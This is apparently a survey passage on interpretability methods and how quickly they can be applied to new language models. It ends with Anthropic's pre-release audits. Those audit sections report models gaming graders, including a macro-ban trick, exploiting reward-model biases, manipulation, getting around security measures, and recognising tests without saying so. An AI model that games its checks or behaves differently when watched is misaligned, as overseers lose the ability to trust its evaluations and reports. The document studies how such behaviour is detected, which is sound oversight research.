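Until recently, researchers had used crosscoders mainly to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied them to separately trained models in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* and found that they tend to learn shared features. This bias arises because a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the training error more than one that helps with only one model's. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had an average $R$ of 0.89, so they still played some part in rebuilding Qwen's activations.

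Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model by fixing the other model's directions for those features at zero. They found a reserved feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for Chinese government narratives in Qwen. The standard crosscoder had found only one broad feature for the Chinese narratives. In a second comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening or suppressing these features changed the models' answers as expected.

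They tested whether a feature was exclusive to one model by translating its direction into the other model, using a map like the one in the stitching paper, and strengthening it in both. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the effects were. A feature with completely different effects in the two models got the top score for exclusivity, though a poor translation would also produce that score. The reserved features scored higher than the most one-sided features of the standard crosscoder.

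In an artificial test with known concepts, the new design found more of the concepts that only one model had, but it also usually labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that this is the right trade-off for safety work because a missed feature is worse than an unnecessary check. However, someone still has to check the candidates, and reserving 5% of the 131,072 features in their crosscoder for Llama and Qwen gave more than 6,500 of them. A crosscoder also learns only from its training text, which here was a mixture of web pages and chats, so it could easily miss a behaviour that appears only in long agent tasks.

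Neither of these comparisons involved a model and its direct successor, and both used models with at most 20 billion parameters. Almost all public transfer tests use open-weight models of about this size or smaller, far below frontier scale. It isn't clear whether transfer gets easier or harder as models grow. Larger models may represent common concepts more similarly, but they also have more room for concepts that an older model lacks.

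### Do old findings still hold?

The published repeats mostly confirm the general finding but not its details. Rhyme planning is the clearest case because the evidence comes from different methods on models released 15 months apart. Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing and found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the word "rabbit" before it began the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same couplet to Claude Opus 4.6 and read its activations with an NLA. At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit.

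They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and converted the edit into a change in the model's activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended lines with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may have been imperfectly captured by the NLA. The corresponding test on Haiku succeeded in 70% of cases, but it used another method and 25 poems, so the lower success rate on Opus 4.6 doesn't show that it plans less.

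Another reason for caution is that Opus 4.6 may have seen the couplet in training. The Haiku study had been public for ten months when Opus 4.6 came out, and the unedited line shown for Opus 4.6, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", matches Haiku's word for word. The experiment would still show that Opus 4.6 had "rabbit" ready at the line break, but a remembered rhyme is weaker evidence of planning than a new one. Repeating the experiment with unpublished couplets would settle this.

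*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a small set of internal representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can report on and reason with. The researchers confirmed the key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because the three models came out within two months of each other, this shows that the findings hold for models of different sizes, but is weaker evidence that they will hold for later generations. One result varied with model size. When the researchers told a model to think about something, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence, the concept tended to appear more often in the activations of larger models. A measurement on a mid-sized Claude could therefore understate what the largest one can do.

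Outsiders have started to test the same ideas on open models. In *J-space, open models*, Elie had an AI model run nearly all the experiments and says they are not an expert in the field, so the results are only suggestive. Elie used the workspace study's Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each word that the model might later output. The layers of Qwen3-1.7B fell into early, middle and late groups, much as they had in Claude. However, the word directions were arranged quite differently from one model to another. On a scale where 1 means identical geometry, two different models typically scored 0.5–0.7, while two separate measurements of the same model scored about 0.997.

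Elie also tested whether a change to the middle layers influences the output for longer than a change anywhere else, as the idea of a workspace that retains information suggests it should. With short texts, the influence of one middle layer seemed to level off after about a dozen tokens. With texts of about 4,000 tokens, it kept fading, and the early layers had the most lasting influence. The workspace study hadn't made this prediction, so the result doesn't contradict its findings. But it shows that a pattern can depend on the length of the test, which matters when researchers compare an old model tested on short prompts with a new one working through long tasks.

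Interventions can also have different effects in different models. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma 2 2B and 9B answer in a particular language and translated them from each model to the other. The translated directions worked nearly as well as the target model's own for some languages, but hardly at all for others. In GPT-2 small, the team found a feature that effectively switches off an attention head by making it attend more to the start of the text. In GPT-2 medium, the translated feature had this effect on one head and the opposite effect on another. A researcher who tested only the first head would have concluded that the finding carried over unchanged.

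## Methods that do without feature dictionaries

A team that uses a method without a feature dictionary doesn't have to check whether an old dictionary fits a new model. Most of these methods take far less work to set up than a dictionary that covers every layer, though natural language autoencoders are expensive. The methods also tend to explain less. Most of them show only what a model represents at a given point, whereas circuit tracing shows how one feature leads to another.

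### Probes and steering vectors

To make the simplest kind of probe, a researcher runs the model on some texts that have the chosen property and some that don't, averages the activations at one layer for each group, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

For a new activation $h$, a high value of $v \cdot h$ suggests that the property is present. The same direction works as a steering vector. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activation, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, pushes the model towards the property. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering vectors for being under evaluation, which they computed by taking the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracting those for a matched control prompt.

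Probes need almost no compute. Running 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each through an 8-billion-parameter model takes less than ten seconds on one H100 at half its maximum speed. Writing and checking the examples takes much longer, but they are ordinary text, so a team can usually reuse them on the next model. Probes are therefore the easiest internal tool to have ready by launch day.

Methods that don't use feature dictionaries can also perform better than those that do. Stanford's *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and using them to steer models.

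However, a probe may pick up information that the model encodes but doesn't use, as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out. The two groups of examples may also differ in some other way, a problem that Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) raises for steering vectors. If all the prompts about testing are formal, the vector will partly represent formality. And a probe can't reveal a behaviour that nobody thought to look for, which is a serious drawback with a new model.

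### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens), which the workspace study introduced, turns an activation into a list of words without any labelled examples. It builds on a simpler method, the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring matrix to an earlier layer's activation, as if the layers in between did nothing. The logit lens works fairly well near the end of the model, but in earlier layers the model uses different coordinates, so the words become gibberish.

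The J-lens first translates the earlier activation into the last layer's coordinates. Suppose a researcher slightly changes the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at that position and at later ones. For very small changes, a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes the effect. The J-lens is an average of these matrices:

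$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\, t,\, u \geq t}{\text{average}} \;\; \frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,u}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}$$

Here, $L$ is the last layer. The average covers 1,000 prompts $p$ of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, with every starting position $t$ and every position $u$ from there onwards. The result is one square matrix per layer. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last steps:

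$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

Here, norm is the model's normalisation, $W_U$ is the fixed matrix that gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top words are those that the activation, on average across many contexts, makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

The averaging separates a concept from its use in one prompt. Strengthening a "spider" direction might make the model more likely to say "eight" after a prompt about legs, or "silk" after one about materials. These effects shrink when averaged over a thousand unrelated prompts, while a general tendency to say "spider" remains.

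For each prompt, fitting the lens takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream, though software can run many passes at once. For the 8-billion-parameter model used earlier to estimate the compute needed for dictionaries, the total is about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations, or five hours on one H100 at half its peak speed. This is about a fiftieth of the estimate for a small cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the same model. The computation grows faster than the model's size because wider models need more passes, but a team short of time can use fewer prompts. In the workspace study, a lens fitted on ten prompts outperformed two older lenses, and more data brought only modest improvements.

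The J-lens also needs no labelling, since each direction corresponds to a word in the model's vocabulary. This may shorten the lag more than the saving in computing power does.

Anyone with a model's weights can fit a lens to it. According to Hugging Face, Neuronpedia has fitted lenses for dozens of open models, including one for Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, using 616 pieces of text. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", this lens's top word was a form of "spider" at layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

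Another older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. It does this best of the three methods, and the J-lens does it worst. But on questions with an unstated intermediate step, the J-lens shows that step, while the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead.

### Do the words matter to the model?

Anthropic's researchers tried swapping one concept for another to test whether the model uses them, since a plausible word on a list doesn't prove that it does. In an invented example, "spider" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "ant" has (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (3, 0, 2). Swapping them changes the activation to (0, 3, 2), leaving the third number unchanged.

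When the researchers made this swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it answered the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, random swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

The swaps were less reliable when the researchers tried the same concept in several kinds of question. Replacing France with China, for instance, should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and double-strength swaps worked in 101.

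A stricter test compared the part of a concept that the J-lens captures with the part it misses. The researchers asked the model to talk about a concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split this concept vector into a combination of 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

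Next, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another, using either the J-lens part of the concept vectors or the remainder, at the same strength. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-lens part and 5% with the remainder.

This is good evidence that the J-lens finds the part of a concept that the model uses in its reports. But the J-lens part was likely to have some advantage, because the researchers derived the lens from effects on output words. This objection applies less to a similar test on unspoken intermediate steps. Swapping the J-lens part in that test changed the final answer in 61% of cases, while swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, a smaller gap but still a large one.

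### What the J-lens misses

About 25 J-lens directions are active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in activations, beyond what random directions would explain. Much of the rest seems to represent grammar and other routine information, but some of it affects what the model does. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, although no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers appeared only when the researchers asked about the line's length.

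The workspace study warns that training could make a harmful behaviour automatic in the same way, so it doesn't treat the J-lens as sufficient for monitoring a model. The words the J-lens produces are also mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

Another problem is that the lens has one direction per token, while many concepts take several tokens. In a test about blackmail, it showed only the fragments "black" and "ext". The researchers tried to fix this by averaging the activations just before each of about 12,700 common words. That worked for longer words, but it needs a few hundred runs of the model per word and, like the tuned lens, sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

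Even a perfect list of words would explain less than a circuit. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts relate or what produced them. Swapping concepts can reveal some of these links, but a researcher has to guess which links to test.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey released an improved version, the J++ lens, which reduces the noise that some token positions add to the average. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it is just as quick to use. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it shows intermediate steps more reliably, but it still describes activations with single tokens.

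### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of that activation. The reconstructor then predicts the activation from the description alone. If the prediction is accurate, the description must contain much of the information in the activation.

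Both models start as copies of the target model, though the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. Without further training, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both models on supervised examples. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries.

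The team then trained both models without the summaries. The verbalizer learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each description $z$ of an activation $h$ based on the reconstruction error:

$$r(h, z) = -\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2$$

Here, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer became more likely to write descriptions that led to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. The share of variance explained rose from 0.3–0.4 after the warm start to 0.6–0.8. It grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain took more steps than the last.

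The reconstruction reward doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, but the team found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

Invented details are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of this kind probably won't solve the problem.

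Researchers can't directly check claims about what a model was internally representing, the way they can check claims about a text by reading it. The team checked one kind of internal claim, that Claude Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test, by changing things that should affect this representation and seeing whether the descriptions changed too. The descriptions mentioned testing more often when the team added a steering vector for being under evaluation. When the team made test prompts more realistic, the descriptions usually mentioned testing less often, and never more often.

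These results make the descriptions more believable, but the measured rate can still be inaccurate. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the team described only 50 tokens of each long response.

### The hidden-motive test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a model from the circuit-tracing study that had a hidden motive. This variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku secretly exploited supposed biases in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. An AI auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the single cause behind the chocolate and other odd behaviours.

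Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor without access to the training data succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The NLA clearly improved the success rate, but most attempts still failed.

The advantage also depended on the auditor's other tools and on the layer the NLA was trained on. When the auditor could search the pretraining text, which contained invented documents about the biases, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The output of NLAs trained at a later layer often mentioned particular biases, but not the general idea of exploiting reward models. Since each NLA covers one layer, a team studying a new model could easily pick the wrong layer.

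The NLA's verbalizer may have drawn on knowledge in its own weights as well as on the activation. Both parts of the NLA started as copies of the model with the hidden motive, so their weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents. This possibility may not matter to an auditor who only wants the right answer, but it makes the test weaker evidence that NLAs read activations accurately.

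### The cost of an NLA

For one layer of Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning part of NLA training took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 chip-hours, and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. Training an SAE with 131,000 features on a billion tokens for the same layer would take about 35 chip-hours, by the operation count used earlier for dictionaries. A real run would be slower, but the SAE would probably still need less compute. NLAs are therefore a counterexample to the idea that newer interpretability tools need less compute than older ones.

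NLAs also take a lot of compute to run. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that anything much longer is impractical, although auditors often work with longer transcripts. Reading an activation with the J-lens takes little more than one matrix multiplication per layer.

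A developer can do some of the NLA training early. Anthropic usually starts its NLAs from early post-training snapshots of a Claude model, and they seem to work on other versions of that model, though the team hasn't studied this carefully. If they do, an NLA could be ready before post-training ends, which would make the tool lag zero or negative.

An NLA gives a richer description of an activation than the J-lens does, but it doesn't show how the model produced that activation. Researchers also can't tell which part of the activation led to a particular sentence in the description, and the verbalizer may add its own inferences.

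### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as what language the text that produced it is in. Karvonen and colleagues gave the method its name. To train an oracle, researchers need activations for which they already know the answers. In one dataset, an initial instruction sets some property of a conversation, for example that the assistant will talk about quantum mechanics, and researchers then ask the oracle about that property.

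This takes ordinary fine-tuning of one model, whereas an NLA takes reinforcement learning with two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from several starting points, including an NLA's verbalizer and a copy of Opus 4.6 that had first learned to recite the tokens before an activation. The copy was cheaper to train than the verbalizer and often made an equally good oracle, so training an NLA isn't currently the most practical way to get an oracle.

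Simple changes to a question's wording shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently made up answers. When asked about the model's response to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Such errors are harder to spot than an NLA's because an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question itself.

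These oracles were trained with a minimal recipe on a single narrow dataset, in a paper that mainly presented a competing method, so better ones may be possible. But an oracle answers only the questions it is asked, and a team investigating strange behaviour in a new model may not know what to ask.

### Reading neurons directly

Goodfire makes a more radical proposal, which is to read a model's own neurons and so remove the dictionary step altogether. In many current models, a neuron in the MLP receives the residual stream $x$ and computes

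$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and the two $w$ vectors are part of the model. The neuron then adds a fixed direction, scaled by $a$, to the residual stream.

Researchers can't rotate these neurons freely, as they can the residual stream, because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function and mixing them would change the model's output. The neurons therefore provide a set of axes that researchers don't have to learn. But a new pretraining run produces different neurons, so old labels don't carry over.

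In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenged the old view that neurons mix too many concepts to be useful. They gave the model incomplete sentences such as "The parents", after which "are" should be more likely than "is". They then ranked the neurons by importance, kept a small group, and set the rest to their average values. They measured how much of the model's behaviour survived with this formula:

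$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here, $m$ is the model's average preference for the correct verb, measured with only the circuit intact ($C$), for the full model ($M$), and with every unit set to its average value ($\varnothing$). A perfect circuit scores 1.

About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score, so the circuits were about as small as those built from SAE features. Earlier studies had usually examined the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Circuits built from those outputs needed roughly 100 times as many units. Arora and colleagues also estimated importance with a method that takes one backward pass, instead of the ten that the usual method took in their tests.

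The circuits consist of the model's own neurons, so they have none of the error terms that an imperfect dictionary introduces. The team also reproduced the study of cities, states and capitals on a chat version of the same model. But their ranking method holds attention patterns fixed, so it shares one of the main limitations of attribution graphs. Verb agreement is also much simpler than the behaviours that worry safety researchers.

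### Goodfire's evidence

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is the strongly positive or strongly negative end of a neuron's range. Another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He argues that many functions that seem unrelated grew out of one another. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one function and how many weak activations he includes.

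Tigges and colleagues ran more controlled tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each run, they silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its expert layers, the parallel MLPs of a mixture-of-experts model. This raised loss by only 2.9%, so the model relies mainly on a small share of its neurons at any one time.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the judge used the description to simulate the neuron's activation at each token. Replacing the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.

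The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because most random passages have nothing to do with a given neuron. Even a vague description such as "American states" would help tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. The simulation test is more informative because it depends on how strongly the neuron fires at each token. The 2.9% figure is an average over many texts, so a rare behaviour that relies on weak activations could have little effect on it.

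Reading neurons still takes some compute. Tigges and colleagues compared the neurons' activity against a collection of 10 billion tokens. The model uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so running it over that much text takes about 34 chip-hours at half an H100's maximum speed, and probably longer in practice. This estimate excludes the agents' work. A team with a new model could start without training a dictionary, but it would still have to find out what the neurons do.

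### How other researchers responded

The blogger thezvi calls the essay good work but warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons is not a like-for-like comparison. The 1.7% figure comes from a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started, which studied GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. That is still a very large increase, although the tools and perhaps the standard for a single meaning have changed.

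Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. Hindustan Times reports a further concern, that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron for pointed objects could also take part in a dangerous plan when it fires together with another neuron. This objection applies to feature dictionaries too, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model is understood once its neurons are labelled.

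*NeuronScope* (2026) reports that many neurons respond to several distinct things and that a single description of such a neuron is often vague. Its method uses AI agents to split a neuron's activity into groups before describing it. Tigges and colleagues also divide neurons into groups of functions, so the two projects disagree less about method than about how many neurons need more than one description.

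The choice of test texts could matter a great deal. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that a good explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. These tests would be useful because a description that works on ordinary text may fail on the inputs a safety team cares about.

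Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells interpretability tools and services, and evidence that people can understand neural networks helps its business. IBTimes UK reports that the company was valued at $1.25 billion in February. Earlier results from Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, make it less likely that the whole claim is wishful thinking. But those results support the narrower claim that neurons make good building blocks for circuits, not that 90% of them have a simple meaning.

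### Costs and depth compared

The table lists the methods in rough order of the compute needed to fit them, with circuit tracing last for comparison. The compute figures come from models of different sizes, so they are only a guide. Neuron reading is the only low-compute method that can also trace a circuit, so it could shorten the lag more than the others if its results hold up on frontier models.

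| Method | What a new model requires | Approximate cost | What it explains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe or steering vector | One direction per property | Seconds of computing, plus examples | Whether one chosen property is present | Anything researchers didn't choose to look for |
| J-lens | One matrix per layer | About 5 chip-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model | Words that an activation disposes the model to say | Most routine processing, and links between concepts |
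| Direct neuron reading | New descriptions, but no trained tool | Tens of chip-hours to record activations, plus the agents' work | What neurons respond to, and circuits between them | Why attention moves information, and possibly the role of weak activations |
| Activation oracle | One fine-tuned copy of the model | Probably less than an NLA | Answers to chosen questions about an activation | How the activation arose; answers may be false |
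| NLA | Two trained copies of the model | Over 576 chip-hours for one layer of a 27-billion-parameter model | A description of an activation in sentences | How the activation arose; details may be false |
| Circuit tracing with a CLT | A dictionary covering every layer, plus labels | At least 250 chip-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model | How features cause one another on a prompt | Why attention moves information, and whatever falls into the error terms |

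## Interpretability used on new models before release

Probes, lenses and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can be ready early enough to use on a model before its release. Anthropic's system cards describe several such uses in audits that look for unwanted behaviour. These audits are more direct evidence of how far tools lag behind models than publication dates are.

They also meet a practical need, because a safety test usually puts the model in an invented situation and records what it does, and the result may be misleading if the model recognises the test. In autumn 2025, Anthropic ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through tests in which a model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Like Claude Sonnet 4.5 two weeks earlier, it made many clear comments about being in a test. In a passage of the Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said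 it was withholding the full results for this reason. It also expected that the model had often recognised the tests without writing so. The passage doesn't say how often this happened, which couldn't be measured from the model's written reasoning.

### Claude Opus 4.6

The system card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, has eleven pages on two techniques that use the model's internals. In one, Anthropic compared the internals of different models. In the other, it weakened the model's representation of being tested and ran the safety tests again. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, weakening that representation should make it behave worse. The researchers calculated the steering vectors from Opus 4.6's own activations, so they did not need to reuse anything from an older model.

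They limited steering changes to a tenth the size of a typical activation in the middle of the model, because that generally kept its answers coherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used an NLA to check what the steering had done in nine of the safety tests. In three, stronger steering steadily reduced both spoken and unspoken signs of test awareness. In the other six, there were almost no such signs to reduce. The steering seems to work, but in most of these tests it could reveal little about the effect of test awareness.

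The NLA itself was more useful for explaining odd behaviour. Early training checkpoints of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, a distressed user wrote entirely in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for someone whose first language was Russian. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the trigger, because the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

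The team then looked at five transcripts in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, respectively. In each, the NLA's descriptions named the right language well before the reply began and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. An NLA that mentioned languages at random wouldn't produce this pattern.

The model settled on a language strangely early, often before any plausible clue. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

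This is one of the best published cases for using interpretability in an audit, because the NLA led to a prediction that people could check without trusting the NLA. The evidence is still incomplete, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report retraining the model without the faulty examples to see whether the switching stopped. They also don't say whether Anthropic fixed the data before launch.

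The team used the NLA to help trace a second problem to training data. Opus 4.6 would sometimes work out the correct answer to a maths problem, such as 24, then repeatedly write a wrong one, such as 48, with growing signs of frustration. The team already suspected that the model had memorised problems paired with wrong answers.

The NLA helped the team avoid misreading the model's behavior with the rigged code tool. When the model reported 491 instead of the tool's 492, the NLA's descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive the user.

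Anthropic had working interpretability tools for Opus 4.6 before launch, including an NLA. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the published cases to show what NLA descriptions are like, and they don't report how many investigations the descriptions didn't help. The language case also involved early checkpoints, which can differ from the model that customers get. An audit before release may therefore lag slightly behind the version that the company launches.

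### How often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the NLA to estimate unspoken test awareness. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if an AI grader judged that at least one description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

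By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed test awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test for destructive actions during coding, such as deleting important files, although it never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic reported 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for ordinary claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed the company to train on their data.

Real coding sessions are a fairer comparison for the two coding figures than general chat. The measure flagged two of 50 sessions from Anthropic's own staff, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing tests. With so few sessions, the true rate could be above 10%. Tests and real use probably do differ, though, since 10 of the 16 tests the researchers examined scored above 5%, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing.

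The percentages themselves are much less meaningful, because there is no record of whether the model took a situation for a test. Its written reasoning may leave this out, and if the researchers asked it afterwards, its answer might be dishonest or based on clues it had missed at the time. Their steering and prompt-editing tests showed that the measure moves in the expected direction, but not that its scale is right.

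The scale depends heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. Suppose, as an invented example, that each description has an independent 0.5% chance of mentioning a test. The share of transcripts that count as aware is then

$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%$$

For the same model, the figure would be 5% with 10 tokens per transcript and 63% with 200. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule arbitrary and recommend using the figures only to compare tests or conditions.

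Test awareness can also mean different things. On SWE-bench Verified, some descriptions named the benchmark, but a model can recognise the format of a well-known set of coding problems without inferring that someone is checking whether it will misbehave. The 16% on the destructive-action test is therefore more worrying than the 26% on SWE-bench Verified, even though it's lower.

### From Mythos Preview to the Claude 5 models

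Interpretability researchers became involved even earlier with Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before its own staff could use the model in agentic tools, according to *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of the system card. The team responsible included interpretability researchers. A day is far too short to develop a new method, so they must have relied on tools that already worked or that they could adapt quickly.

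Anthropic also used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to search through transcripts from the model's training. *White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the summary, describes an automated system that flagged a transcript when a feature of interest was in the top 1% of its range. The search found episodes of manipulation and of getting around security measures. In one, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active as the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. SAE features suit this kind of search because reading them takes far less computation than reading NLA descriptions.

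The NLA was useful for examining individual transcripts. In one training task, the instructions prohibited macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to its script that set the variable "No_macro_used" to true. Its written reasoning did not mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the extra line as a trick to mislead it. The line looks suspicious even without an NLA, which supports this reading, but the NLA would be harder to trust if the output looked innocent.

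*Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's internal methods also suggested Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Anthropic repeated the SAE search for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos Preview card. The audits were becoming routine, and researchers no longer had to wait long for tools to study a new model.

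Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed two months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports interpretability evidence that their shared underlying model represented its own reckless actions as transgressions. It also reports that the model didn't always write down its awareness of tests and graders. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the card, the model showed hidden awareness of a grader in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks where the grader was easy to cheat, and it actively exploited this in 6%. The blog adds that this affected how the model presented its work, not the code itself.

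### The November 2026 audit

Anthropic used a newer version of the hand-read audit for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which also share one model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the process. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for test awareness means that the internal readings linked the awareness to a choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5, all earlier models.

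In order of release, those four figures rise every time. If Anthropic used equally good tools on each model, test awareness grew noticeably in three and a half months. The figures for older models can't extend this trend backwards, because Anthropic was counting different things:

| Model | Share | Transcripts examined | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16% | Tests of destructive actions while coding | At least one of 50 NLA descriptions referred to a test |
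| Opus 4.6 | 26% | SWE-bench Verified problems | The same |
| Mythos Preview | 29% | Main behavioural tests | Internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test |
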